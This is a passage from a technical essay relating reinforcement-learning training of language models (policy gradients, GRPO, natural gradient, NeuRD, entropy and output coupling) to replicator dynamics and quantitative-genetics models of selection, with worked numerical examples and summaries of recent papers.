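In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) describe a related effect in diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in masked words over several steps. Several sequences of steps can lead to the same answer and earn the same reward. If training happens to sample one sequence slightly more often, that sequence gets more updates and becomes even more likely. They call this trajectory locking, and they remedy it by training towards the same target as KL-penalised fine-tuning, which preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded sequences.

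### The natural gradient

One way to recover replicator dynamics is to change how the algorithm measures step size. Ordinary gradient ascent measures it by the change in the parameters, but the same change can have very different effects on the shares. Raising the logit by 0.1 produces a KL divergence between old and new shares of about 0.00125 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.00005, or 25 times less, when p is 0.01.

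Fisher information measures this sensitivity. For one parameter it is the variance of the score,

F = E[U²]

and for several parameters it is the matrix of all variances and covariances of the score's entries. A small change δ in one parameter produces a KL divergence of about F × δ² / 2. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient divided by F or, with several parameters, multiplied by the inverse of the matrix. Among small updates with the same KL divergence, it gives the largest rise in average reward.

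With two options and one logit, the score is 1 − p for the better option and −p for the other, so

F = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

When two options differ in reward by 1 and the better one has probability p, the ordinary gradient with respect to the logit and the Fisher information are both p(1 − p). The natural gradient is their ratio, which is 1, so following it raises the logit at a constant rate however rare the better option is. The probability p then grows at the rate p(1 − p), as under replicator dynamics.

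With one logit per option, multiplying the Fisher matrix by any list of numbers v(a) gives π(a) × (v(a) − v̄), where v̄ is the average of v under the shares. The natural gradient is the v that makes this product equal the ordinary gradient, π(a) × A(a). The advantages solve this equation because their average is zero. Adding the same constant to each advantage gives another solution, but the constant doesn't affect the shares. In the example, the natural gradient is (−0.6, 0.4, 2.4). Adding η times these numbers to the logits is a step of multiplicative weights, and in small steps it is replicator dynamics.

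In statistical terms, the policy gradient is the covariance of reward and score, and F is the variance of the score. The natural gradient divides the covariance by the variance, which gives the slope of a best-fit line: how steeply reward rises with the score, regardless of how much the score varies.

In the running example, the natural gradient raises the average reward about four times as fast as the plain gradient at the same step size, mostly because it takes a longer step. When both updates are scaled to produce the same small KL divergence, the plain gradient achieves 87% of the natural gradient's gain. A larger step size could therefore make up most of the difference here, but no single step size works for every stage of training, because the slowdown depends on the current shares.

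The algorithm needs the inverse of the matrix, which is an obstacle for a large model because half a billion parameters give the matrix about 2.5 × 10^17 entries. Rad and colleagues label replicator dynamics "GRPO with KL regularization", which suggests a method that needs less computation. The label fits an algorithm that finds the exact best trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the latest policy at every update. Adding a KL penalty to the objective and taking one gradient step does not find this trade-off. The step starts at the latest policy, where the penalty's gradient is zero, so it is the same as the ordinary policy gradient step.

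### Cross's learning rule

The other way to recover replicator dynamics is to update the shares directly instead of through logits, as Cross's learning rule does. After drawing option a, the rule adds η × r(a) × (1 − π(a)) to that option's share and subtracts η × r(a) × π(b) from the share of every other option b. REINFORCE without a baseline, as Russell and colleagues write it out, makes exactly these changes to the logits.

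With η = 0.1, the rule gives the following new shares in the example:

| Option drawn | Probability | New share of A | New share of B | New share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Average | | 0.564 | 0.312 | 0.124 |

The average changes are −0.036, 0.012 and 0.024, exactly a tenth of the replicator rates. A single draw can still change the shares a lot, as the row for C shows. The rule also requires rewards between 0 and 1/η, since otherwise a share could become negative.

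A person choosing among a few options could follow this rule, but a language model has no separate parameter for each answer's probability. Replicator dynamics therefore accurately describes one simple kind of learning from reward, though not the kind engineers use.

### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes and colleagues wanted an algorithm that works with neural networks but adapts as quickly as replicator dynamics. In 2019 they used matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, to show that the ordinary policy gradient adapts more slowly. The "even" player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In their test, the opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. After each round the learner saw what both choices would have earned, so sampling noise did not affect its learning.

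Always choosing tails would have earned 0.2 per round on average. Multiplicative weights had almost the same regret regardless of the number of rounds. The policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even though the researchers tuned its step size for each game length. They then gave the learner a third choice, forfeiting the round, which always lost 1. This didn't affect multiplicative weights, but the policy gradient's regret now grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so it lost a fixed amount per round compared with always choosing tails.

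The extra factor π(a) explains the failure. Suppose that when the opponent switches to tails, the learner's shares are 0.95 for heads, 0.04 for tails and 0.01 for forfeiting. Tails now earns 1 and the other two earn −1. The logit of tails gains on that of heads at a rate of 2 under multiplicative weights, but at only 0.15 under the policy gradient. The logit of tails rises slowly because tails is rare, and the logit of heads falls slowly because heads is so common that its reward is close to the average.

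Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD) fixes this by dropping the factor. It uses the ordinary gradient to adjust the network so that each logit moves towards its old value plus η times the option's advantage. Hennes and colleagues describe this as a one-line change to the policy gradient. They prove that it is equivalent to using a natural gradient for the softmax step and an ordinary gradient for the rest of the network, so it does not need the inverse of the full Fisher matrix. With a single decision and one logit per option, NeuRD is identical to multiplicative weights.

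They also trained small neural networks on two simplified forms of poker and on Goofspiel, a bidding card game. To make the task harder, they periodically reversed the sign of all rewards. Across 40 random starting points per game, NeuRD approached equilibrium play faster than the policy gradient in all three games.

These tests gave the algorithm an estimate of every option's value. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) showed that training from single draws is harder. To estimate a sum over all options from one draw, an algorithm has to divide by the probability of that draw. This division cancels the factor π(a) in the policy gradient, but NeuRD has no such factor, so the division remains, as in EXP3.

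In the running example with a baseline of 1.6, drawing C raises C's logit by 2.16 under REINFORCE and by 21.6 under NeuRD. The variance of a single update is 0.62 under REINFORCE and 42 under NeuRD. NeuRD's variance is higher partly because its average update is longer, but it is still higher relative to the squared length of the average update, at 6.8 compared with 3.1 for REINFORCE.

Morrill and colleagues proposed a version that adds a constant to the probability before dividing, and tested it on two single-player tasks, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole. Setting the constant to 1, which makes the division have no effect, gave roughly the best results. With this setting, NeuRD nearly matched the policy gradient at catching the ball, but it did substantially worse at balancing the pole. The comparison favoured the policy gradient, because the researchers used the policy gradient's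 best step size. Even so, the results give no reason to expect NeuRD to improve training on a fixed task.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Rad and colleagues used GRPO's share equation to study mistakes made by the programs that check a model's answers, for instance when a set of unit tests misses a bug. Youden's index, Y, is the probability that a correct answer passes the check (the true-positive rate) minus the probability that a wrong answer passes (the false-positive rate). Y is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin flip.

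A correct answer's expected reward exceeds a wrong answer's by Y. With one logit controlling the probability p of a correct answer, GRPO in large groups gives

dp/dt = η × (Y / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. The sign of Y decides the direction. If Y is positive the model becomes more accurate, if Y is zero it drifts at random, and if Y is negative it learns to be wrong. Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate": noise delays the outcome but does not alter it.

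The delay depends on more than Y, because the two kinds of error affect σ differently. For example, suppose two checkers both have Y = 0.7 and the model is right 1% of the time. The first checker rejects 30% of correct answers and passes no wrong ones, and the formula predicts that learning is 1.2 times slower than with a perfect checker. The second rejects 10% of correct answers and passes 20% of wrong ones, and the predicted slowdown is 5.8 times. When correct answers are rare, even a small false-positive rate can let through more wrong answers than right ones.

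To test the threshold, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They flipped the checker's verdicts at random at fixed rates and trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. Afterwards it solved:

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Y | Problems solved |
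|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose for every positive Y, barely changed at zero and collapsed at −0.1, as predicted. But this prediction does not depend on the details of the equation. If wrong answers receive more reward than correct ones on average, any method that increases reward will favour wrong answers, so replicator dynamics and the plain policy gradient have the same threshold.

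Comparing learning speeds is a more demanding test, and the results are mixed. At 12.8% accuracy and Y = 0.3, the formula predicts that learning should be 2.3 times faster with the checker whose only mistake is rejecting correct answers than with the one whose only mistake is passing wrong ones. The first checker did produce the larger gain, 3.2 points against 1.8. Rad and colleagues link this result to their finding that, late in training, errors disappear faster if the checker never rejects a correct answer. But that finding would favour the second checker, so the early effect of false positives is a better explanation.

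At Y = −0.1, accuracy collapsed much faster than the formula predicts. The decline should have started almost eight times more slowly than the improvement with the better of the two Y = 0.3 checkers, yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points, about four times as much as it rose with that checker. The researchers suggest that failing models write longer answers, which exceed the length limit and get no reward. This would reject more correct answers and lower Y further. The formula also describes a single prompt, whereas a real model's accuracy varies widely between prompts. The experiment was too short to show whether noisy and perfect checkers lead to the same final accuracy.

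Random flips also do less harm than many real grading mistakes. If a unit test is missing, the same wrong program passes every time. Suppose correct answers pass 90% of the time and wrong ones pass 10% of the time on average, but one particular wrong answer always passes. Y is still 0.8, but that wrong answer has the highest expected reward, so training will favour it in the long run.

Rad and colleagues write that "GRPO is like a natural selection" and say their equation takes the form of replicator dynamics. But their equation for two kinds of answers contains the square of p(1 − p), where replicator dynamics has p(1 − p). Later in the paper they restore the replicator form by defining fitness as π(a) × A(a) instead of A(a), up to GRPO's rescaling. Under this definition, an above-average answer becomes fitter merely by being common. Biologists also study fitness that depends on frequency,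 but here the dependence comes from the learning rule, because the checker scores an answer the same way whether it is common or rare.

As with Bayes' rule, any smooth change in shares fits the replicator equation if one defines fitness afterwards to match it. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) distinguishes such definitional identities from exact reductions, which are backed by a theorem, and from structural analogies, in which two models share a form but the map between them can fail. The ordinary policy gradient is only structurally analogous to replicator dynamics, whereas the natural gradient meets the standard for an exact reduction when rewards are fixed and each option has one logit.

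### Entropy as a Price equation

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ π(a) × log π(a)

Entropy is zero when one option has the whole share and highest when all shares are equal. Researchers track it because a policy with low entropy keeps producing the same few outputs, which leaves it little to learn from.

The entropy is minus the average of log π(a), so the Price equation applies with log π(a) as the trait. This trait changes with every update, which means that the transmission term is not zero. Writing π′ for the new shares,

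entropy loss = Cov(ω, log π) + KL(π′, π)

The covariance is positive if options that were already common gain share. The transmission term is the average of log π′(a) − log π(a) under the new shares, which is the KL divergence of π′ from π.

In the running example, one gradient step with η = 1 gives a covariance of −0.1358 and a divergence of 0.0333. The entropy loss is −0.1025, so entropy rises from 0.898 to 1.000. This happens because the most common option is the worst. If A and C swap shares, so that C starts with 0.6, the same kind of step lowers entropy from 0.898 to 0.663.

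Predicting the loss requires an assumption about ω. For a small gradient step with one logit per option, ω(a) − 1 is approximately η × π(a) × A(a) minus its average, and the KL divergence is small enough to ignore. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the resulting formula:

entropy loss ≈ η × Cov(log π, π × A)

With the natural gradient, A replaces π × A. For multiplicative weights, the result is exact even for large steps. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) shows that as η increases, entropy falls at the rate Cov(log π, A) + η × Var(A), with both terms calculated under the updated shares. Integrating the first term over the step gives the covariance in the Price equation, and integrating the second gives the KL divergence.

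Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, used this covariance to explain why entropy collapses in training. Without intervention, entropy dropped sharply early in their runs, and performance then levelled off. They reported that the change in entropy matched the covariance exactly, and that the covariance stayed mostly positive. The intuition, according to a summary in the documentation of the training library verl, *Recipe* (2025), is that a high advantage reduces entropy when the output is likely and increases it when the output is rare.

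To remedy this, they restricted updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. The better of their two methods raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) did not find the same match. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five ways and, at each step, recorded the change in entropy and the covariances for the ordinary and natural gradients. All three quantities fluctuated a good deal, and the rank correlations between the covariances and the entropy change were generally weak.

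They suggest that the optimiser explains this. The formula assumes that each logit moves in proportion to its gradient, but engineers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam, which can reverse the prediction. In a small example, three options have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 2, 3 and 0.6. A gradient step with η = 0.1 lowers the entropy by 0.0017, while Adam's first step with the same η raises it by 0.0064. The most common option's reward is only slightly below average, so its gradient is tiny, but Adam lowers its logit by as much as it raises the best option's.

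Jin and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis but did not test it by repeating the runs with plain gradient steps. The weak correlations could have other causes. A few sampled answers give a noisy estimate of a covariance, and the options of a real model share parameters, so an update on one prompt can change the entropy on others. Calculating the covariance from the realised ω, as Soubki and colleagues did for other traits, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the realised covariance plus the KL divergence matched the entropy change while the predicted covariance did not, the error would come from the assumption about ω.

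The two sets of results are also less contradictory than they look. A covariance that is positive at nearly every step would explain why entropy falls over a whole run, even if its size were a poor predictor of which steps lower entropy most.

Other experiments by Jin and colleagues cast doubt on how much the covariance matters for performance. They compared one of Cui and colleagues' methods, which ignores some high-covariance tokens, with a method that ignores the same proportion of tokens picked at random from those with positive advantages. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was almost the same, 44.96% and 44.88%, although the covariance method left the model with more than three times as much entropy. In another run, they used an adjustable bonus to hold entropy near its starting level. The model still improved, reaching 45.35%, compared with 44.99% for GRPO without the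 bonus. This conflicts with Cui and colleagues' view that a model gains performance by using up its entropy.

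## Shared parameters: options that cannot change independently

A policy with one logit per option can adjust each option's probability separately, except that the probabilities must add up to one. A language model cannot, because even with a trillion parameters it has far fewer parameters than possible answers, and each answer's probability depends on most of them. An update that favours one answer therefore changes the probabilities of others too.

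### The change in a trait's average

Take a trait with a fixed value s(a) for each option, such as the length of an answer. Its average depends on the parameters only through the shares, as the average reward does, so its gradient has the same form:

∇E[s] = Cov(s, U)

A small change in the parameters changes the average by roughly the inner product of this gradient and the change, meaning that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A policy-gradient step changes the parameters by η × Cov(r, U), so

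Δ(average s) ≈ η × Cov(s, U) · Cov(r, U)

The trait becomes more common if the parameters that training raises tend to promote it. Because the values of a trait inside the model change with the parameters, the formula for such a trait must include a transmission term, η × E[∇s] · Cov(r, U).

The two covariances can come from different prompts, so training on one set of questions can change a trait on questions that never appear in training. In Soubki and colleagues' models, for example, hint-following carried over to a fixed set of test questions. If every prompt had its own logits, the inner product between different prompts would be zero and nothing would carry over.

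### Coupling between outputs

The formula also gives the change in a single option's share. Define the coupling between two outputs as the inner product of their scores:

K(a, b) = U(a) · U(b)

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, use this quantity to study how training on one answer affects another. If the model produces b and b has a positive advantage, the update raises the log-probability of a when K(a, b) is positive and lowers it when K(a, b) is negative. Averaging over everything the model might produce gives, for small steps,

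dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × Σ π(b) × K(a, b) × A(b)

This looks like replicator dynamics, except that the sum replaces the advantage of a. The sum also includes the advantages of all the other options, so an option's probability can increase because of rewards for other options.

The equation reduces to replicator dynamics if each option's coupling with itself is 1/π(a) − 1 and its coupling with every other option is −1. Options then affect each other only because their probabilities must sum to 1. The ordinary policy gradient does not give these values even when each option has its own logit. In the original example, C's coupling is 1.26 with itself, −0.24 with A and 0.06 with B, whereas replicator dynamics would require 9, −1 and −1.

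### A below-average option that grows

Suppose the policy in the running example has only one adjustable parameter, which raises the logits of B and C by the same amount and does not change A's. Suppose also that B's reward falls from 2 to 0.8, making B the worst option. The average reward is then 0.6 + 0.24 + 0.4 = 1.24.

To find the scores, describe each option by a feature that says how much the parameter raises its logit: 0 for A, and 1 for B and C. The score is the option's feature minus the average feature, as *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) shows for any softmax policy whose logits are linear in shared features. The average feature is 0.4, so the scores are −0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The gradient is

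0.6 × 1 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.6 = 0.144

It is positive, so training raises the parameter. The last three columns compare how fast the shares change under three rules:

| Option | Share | Reward | Advantage | Replicator dynamics | Policy gradient, separate logits | Policy gradient, shared parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | −0.24 | −0.144 | −0.027 | −0.035 |
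| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.44 | −0.132 | −0.010 | +0.026 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 2.76 | +0.276 | +0.037 | +0.009 |

With the shared parameter, B grows although its reward is below average, which cannot happen under replicator dynamics. It gains three times as much share as C. In the coupling equation, the logarithm of B's share rises at a rate of 0.086 because C's high reward contributes 0.099 and A's below-average reward contributes 0.035, which together outweigh the −0.048 from B's own reward.

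Further training does not correct this. The parameter never changes the ratio of B to C, so as A disappears, the share of B, the worst option, approaches 75% and the share of C approaches 25%. The average reward rises from 1.24 toward 1.6. In effect, selection is between A, with a reward of 1, and the pair of B and C, with an average reward of 1.6.

A trait's average can also stay the same even though the trait correlates strongly with reward. For example, if a trait is 0.25 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, its correlation with reward is 0.95. But its average is 0.25 in both groups, so training this parameter cannot change it.

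### The part of the reward that is linear in the score

The natural gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, lets us generalize these examples. We can use least squares to fit the rewards with a weighted sum of the entries of the score, where w denotes the weights and r̂(a) the fitted reward. The appendix of *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), crediting Kakade's 2001 work, states that the weights w are the natural gradient.

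A natural-gradient step therefore changes the parameters by η × w, and the average of a trait by

η × Cov(s, U) · w = η × Cov(s, r̂)

Now fit the trait in the same way and call the result ŝ. What the fit leaves over is uncorrelated with every entry of the score, and so with r̂. Hence

Δ(average s) ≈ η × Cov(ŝ, r̂)

Only the parts of the reward and the trait that are linear in the score affect the change. If every option has its own logit, the linear fits to the reward and the trait are both perfect, and the formula gives η × Cov(s, r), as under replicator dynamics. With shared parameters, the options' shares follow replicator dynamics with the fitted reward r̂ in place of r.

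In the example, the fitted rewards are 1 for A and 1.6 for both B and C. The ordinary policy gradient is 0.144 with either the fitted or the true rewards. The flattery trait from earlier has values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and its fitted values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. The covariance between the fitted rewards and the fitted flattery values is 0.058, so flattery initially rises at that rate under the natural gradient, compared with 0.154 under replicator dynamics.

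*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses the error of such a fit, called the compatible function approximation error, to measure how well a policy's parameters can capture the advantages. The error is large here because the parameter captures only about a tenth of the variance in the true rewards (0.086 out of 0.854).

### Breeding values and Lande's equation

Geneticists use the same kind of fit. As *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains, an organism's breeding value for a trait is a weighted sum of the alleles it carries, with weights from a linear regression. The alleles correspond to the entries of the score, and the breeding value to ŝ. If an allele helps only in combination with another, the breeding value misses part of its effect. The response to selection is the covariance between breeding values and fitness, a result that *The ‘algebra of evolution’*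 calls Robertson's Secondary Theorem of Natural Selection. Fisher's theorem has the same restriction in its genetic form, which uses the variance of the breeding values for fitness.

Over more than 40 years, the blue tits in one study began to lay their eggs earlier in spring. Laying date was heritable, and selection favoured earlier dates. But *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* reports that the breeding values showed no trend over time, which fits with a lack of genetic covariance between laying date and fitness. This differs slightly from the example, where the trait that could not change had no linear part at all, because laying date had a heritable part that did not covary with fitness.

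For several traits at once, quantitative geneticists use Lande's equation:

change in average traits = G × β

Here β lists the slopes of log average fitness against each trait's average, and G is the matrix of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. Suppose the slope is 0.2 for body size and −0.05 for tail length, so selection favours larger bodies and shorter tails. If both traits have a genetic variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, average tail length changes by 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.05) = 0.05. Tails get longer because of their covariance with body size, even though selection favours shorter ones, much as B grew because of its link with C.

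Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives Lande's equation from the Price equation by dropping the transmission term and approximating fitness as linear near the average trait. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes Lande's equation as literally gradient ascent, and blames a tradition in computing for the idea that evolution must be a gradient-free method.

A neural network has a similar equation. Let D be the matrix of derivatives of the average traits with respect to the parameters, and suppose that the parameters affect the average reward only through these traits. If β now lists the slopes of the average reward, a policy-gradient step gives

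change in average traits ≈ η × D Dᵀ × β

where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns swapped. In biology, as Vanchurin shows, the covariance matrix of the traits is D × M × Dᵀ. D now holds the derivatives of the traits with respect to the genotype, and M is the covariance matrix of genotypes in the population. The two equations have the same form, but ordinary gradient ascent has the identity matrix in place of M.

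The comparison fails here because M measures differences among individuals. In a population of identical clones, M is zero and selection has nothing to act on. A single network has no differences among individuals either, but it still learns because D Dᵀ comes from its architecture and current weights. Training needs variation in the network's outputs to estimate the gradient, but that variation does not determine D Dᵀ in the way that genetic variation determines G.

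Frank treats this as a change of interpretation, in which the covariance matrix and the geometry of a single network are both metrics, matrices that convert a slope into a movement. That is enough for a single step, but over many steps the two matrices change for different reasons. Selection can use up genetic variation, while mutation renews it and mating reshuffles it. In a network, the matrix changes because each update changes the weights. What biologists know about how G evolves therefore does not carry over to D Dᵀ.

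### Neural tangent covariance

One way to write the analogy is to define a "neural tangent covariance" between any two quantities x and y that depend on a network's parameters:

ntcov(x, y) = ∇x · ∇y

Under gradient ascent on the average reward J, with time measured so that η is 1, any such quantity x changes at the rate ntcov(x, J). This mirrors the genetic rule that a trait changes at the rate of its genetic covariance with fitness. The quantity ntcov is named after covariance because it behaves like one in calculations (doubling x doubles the result, for instance), but it involves no averaging over individuals in a population.

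The neural tangent variance, ntcov(x, x), measures how strongly x responds to changes in the parameters. Suppose x is the probability p that a model asks a clarifying question, and the reward is 1 for asking and 0 for not asking. Then p grows at a rate equal to its own neural tangent variance. This need not be proportional to p(1 − p), the ordinary variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p.

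If one logit controls p, the neural tangent variance is [p(1 − p)]², not p(1 − p). This is the rate already found for the plain policy gradient, whereas p(1 − p) is the rate for replicator dynamics, where an actual variance among individuals determines the rate. At p = 1%, p(1 − p) is 0.0099 and the neural tangent variance is 0.000098, about a hundred times smaller. In a larger network, the neural tangent variance is also multiplied by the squared length of the logit's gradient, which depends on the architecture and the weights.

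When behaviours share parameters, a rare one can spread faster through rewards for a common one than through its own rewards. Suppose the same parameter controls clarifying questions on two prompts, with a probability of 50% on the first and 1% on the second. If only questions on the first prompt earn a reward, the parameter rises at a rate of 0.25 and the probability on the second prompt rises at 0.0099 × 0.25, or about 0.0025. That is about 25 times as fast as if only questions on the second prompt earned the reward.

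### Coupling in language models

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) studies coupling at the level of single tokens. A language model computes a list of features from the text so far, and a final layer, the classifier, turns them into a logit for each possible next token. Tomihari splits the effect that training on one text has on the model's output for another into two parts. One depends on how similar the two texts' features are, and the other on how training changes the features.

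The features were quite similar even between unrelated samples. Their average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. Tomihari proved that if the inner products of features are never negative, the first part of a positively rewarded update favours the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the text. The model therefore becomes more confident in tokens it already tends to produce, which could help explain why outputs become less diverse after training. This argument applies to positive rewards. When the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, updates on answers below the mean push their tokens down, again whatever the text.

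Huang and colleagues measured coupling between whole answers. They collected correct answers by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to MATH-500 problems and had another language model sort them by solution method. Coupling was substantially more positive between answers that used the same method than between answers that used different methods, where it was weak or negative.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. The score averages to zero, so the couplings of any answer with all possible answers, weighted by their shares, also average to zero. Positive couplings must therefore come with negative ones. But nothing guarantees that the positive ones fall within solution methods that people recognise. The finding suggests that rewarding one proof by induction, for example, makes other proofs by induction of the same result more likely.

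### The claim that training settles on one strategy

Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a set of answers that have positive coupling with each other and nearly the same coupling as each other with any given answer outside the set. When they sum the coupling equation over each strategy, they find that its share grows at a rate proportional to its current share times its fitness, which depends on couplings with answers to all the training problems. They point out that a correct but specialised method can therefore lose share, because updates on other problems favour more general methods.

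Their main theorem says that GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, concentrate nearly all the probability for a problem on a single strategy, with high probability. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The division of answers into strategies stays as it was at the start of training.
- The couplings, and the shares of answers within each strategy, stay almost fixed while the shares of the strategies change. The researchers argue that long answers justify this, because couplings then change more slowly than shares.
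- The number of tokens in an answer is large, 1/η is much larger than that number, and the cube of that number is much larger than 1/η.
- No two strategies for a problem have exactly the same average advantage, after corrections for clipping and similar effects.

The last assumption may not hold when rewards are right-or-wrong, because two methods that always reach the correct answer earn the same reward. Training may still favour the more common method, as it does between equally good options with separate logits, but through a different mechanism from the one in the proof.

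Under a second theorem, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy. Huang and colleagues argue that training eventually leaves the model with too few, and that this is why accuracy sometimes collapses late in a run. The two proofs use incompatible estimates of how fast training changes a strategy's share. The relative change per update is of order η times the square of the answer's length in the first proof, where η is the step size, and of order η in the second. For answers of 1,000 tokens and a step size of 0.000001, these are about 1 and 0.000001. If the second estimate is right, the shares barely change during the period in which they collapse according to the first theorem. The contradiction between the theorems may therefore come from the approximations and not from training.

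The experiments give more direct evidence that something like this happens. In several runs, accuracy improved and then fell abruptly. Before the fall, an index of how closely the answers in a group align rose above its normal range. The index is the squared length of the summed scores divided by the sum of their squared lengths. It uses scores for the logits because the full scores would take too much memory. Its value is about 1 for unrelated answers and 16 for a group of 16 identical ones, and the alarm threshold was 1.013. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, concentration did not necessarily lower accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the small number of possible answers, which breaks a condition of their second theorem.

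They also tested a remedy called Mesh Learning. For each training problem, another model generates four solution methods, and a penalty keeps any one of them from growing much faster than the rest. With Mesh Learning, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% for the best standard method. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain is about four problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the same model gained 2.5 points, from 84.3% to 86.8%.

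Suggesting the methods without the penalty brought little or no improvement on most tests, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the methods in balance. This supports the advice to preserve several strategies. But it does not show that coupling caused the collapse, because a policy with separate logits also loses variety among equally good answers.

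## When mutation and selection amount to a gradient step

In most comparisons so far, the population has been a set of outputs from one model. Selection can also act on a population of models, each with its own list of parameters, much as it acts on organisms with different genomes. If the lists follow a normal distribution, one round of selection moves their average exactly along a gradient.

### Selection on a normal distribution of models

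Let the parameter lists θ have mean μ and covariance matrix M, and let W(θ) be the fitness of a model with parameters θ. Now treat whole models as the options. The score function is the gradient of the log-density with respect to μ, which for a normal distribution is

U(θ) = M⁻¹ × (θ − μ)

The log-derivative identity behind REINFORCE gives the gradient of average fitness:

∇E[W] = E[W U] = M⁻¹ × Cov(W, θ)

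Selection gives each model the relative weight ω = W / E[W]. With the parameters themselves as the trait, Price's selection term is Cov(ω, θ), or Cov(W, θ) / E[W]. Substituting from the line above,

change in μ = M × ∇E[W] / E[W] = M × ∇log E[W]

The mean therefore moves by exactly the covariance matrix times the gradient of log average fitness, even if the fitness function has jumps. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, start from the same gradient and note that averaging fitness over a smooth distribution gives a smooth function even if fitness is discontinuous.

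The Fisher information for the mean of a normal distribution with covariance M is M⁻¹, so multiplying the ordinary gradient by M gives the natural gradient. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, describe selection as movement along the natural gradient that the population induces. Replicator dynamics with a handful of options also follow the natural gradient, and *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) states the same for continuous distributions, normal or not.

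### Variance as step size

With a single parameter, M is the variance σ². If fitness is exp(kθ), its average over the population is exp(kμ + k²σ²/2). The logarithm of this average has slope k with respect to μ, so the mean moves by kσ² per generation. With k = 2 and σ² = 0.25, it moves by 0.5. Doubling the variance would double the movement, so the variance acts as the step size η.

In this special case, selection leaves the variance at 0.25 because a normal distribution has an endless tail of better models. A finite population has a best model, and without new variants the mean can never pass it. In a population of 100, the best model lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the starting mean, or 1.25 here.

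Selection also reduces variation when fitness has a peak, even in an infinite population. Let fitness be exp(2θ − 2θ²), which is highest at θ = 0.5, and start again from a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25. One round of selection moves the mean to 0.25 and halves the variance. The second round moves the mean by only 0.083, and after nine rounds it is still 0.05 short of the peak, with a variance of 0.025. If mutation adds 0.125 to the variance after every round, the remaining distance halves each time and falls to 0.001 after nine rounds.

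For this kind of fitness function, each round moves the mean by

(slope of log fitness at the mean) / (curvature + 1/σ²)

where the curvature is 4. In a very narrow population 1/σ² dominates, and the rule becomes ordinary gradient ascent with step size σ². In a very wide one the curvature dominates, and the rule becomes Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature and so jumps straight to the peak. Otwinowski and LaMont relate selection to Newton's method under similar assumptions.

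Biological populations cannot control their variance and, as Frank points out, mutation may take a long time to replace the variance that strong selection removes. Engineers can avoid this problem with algorithms such as CMA-ES, a popular search method that draws candidate solutions from a normal distribution. CMA-ES keeps adjusting the distribution's covariance matrix so that the search stays wide in directions where performance curves little.

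### A single lineage

A gradient step can also arise in a single lineage, without a population distribution. Suppose a parent's genome is a list of real numbers, and fitness is a fixed function f of that list. The parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant, whose mutation is tiny and equally likely to point in any direction. The mutant becomes the next parent with probability s(x), which never falls as its fitness advantage x over the copy rises. Otherwise the copy becomes the next parent and the process repeats with the same genome, so a "step" means the next successful mutation.

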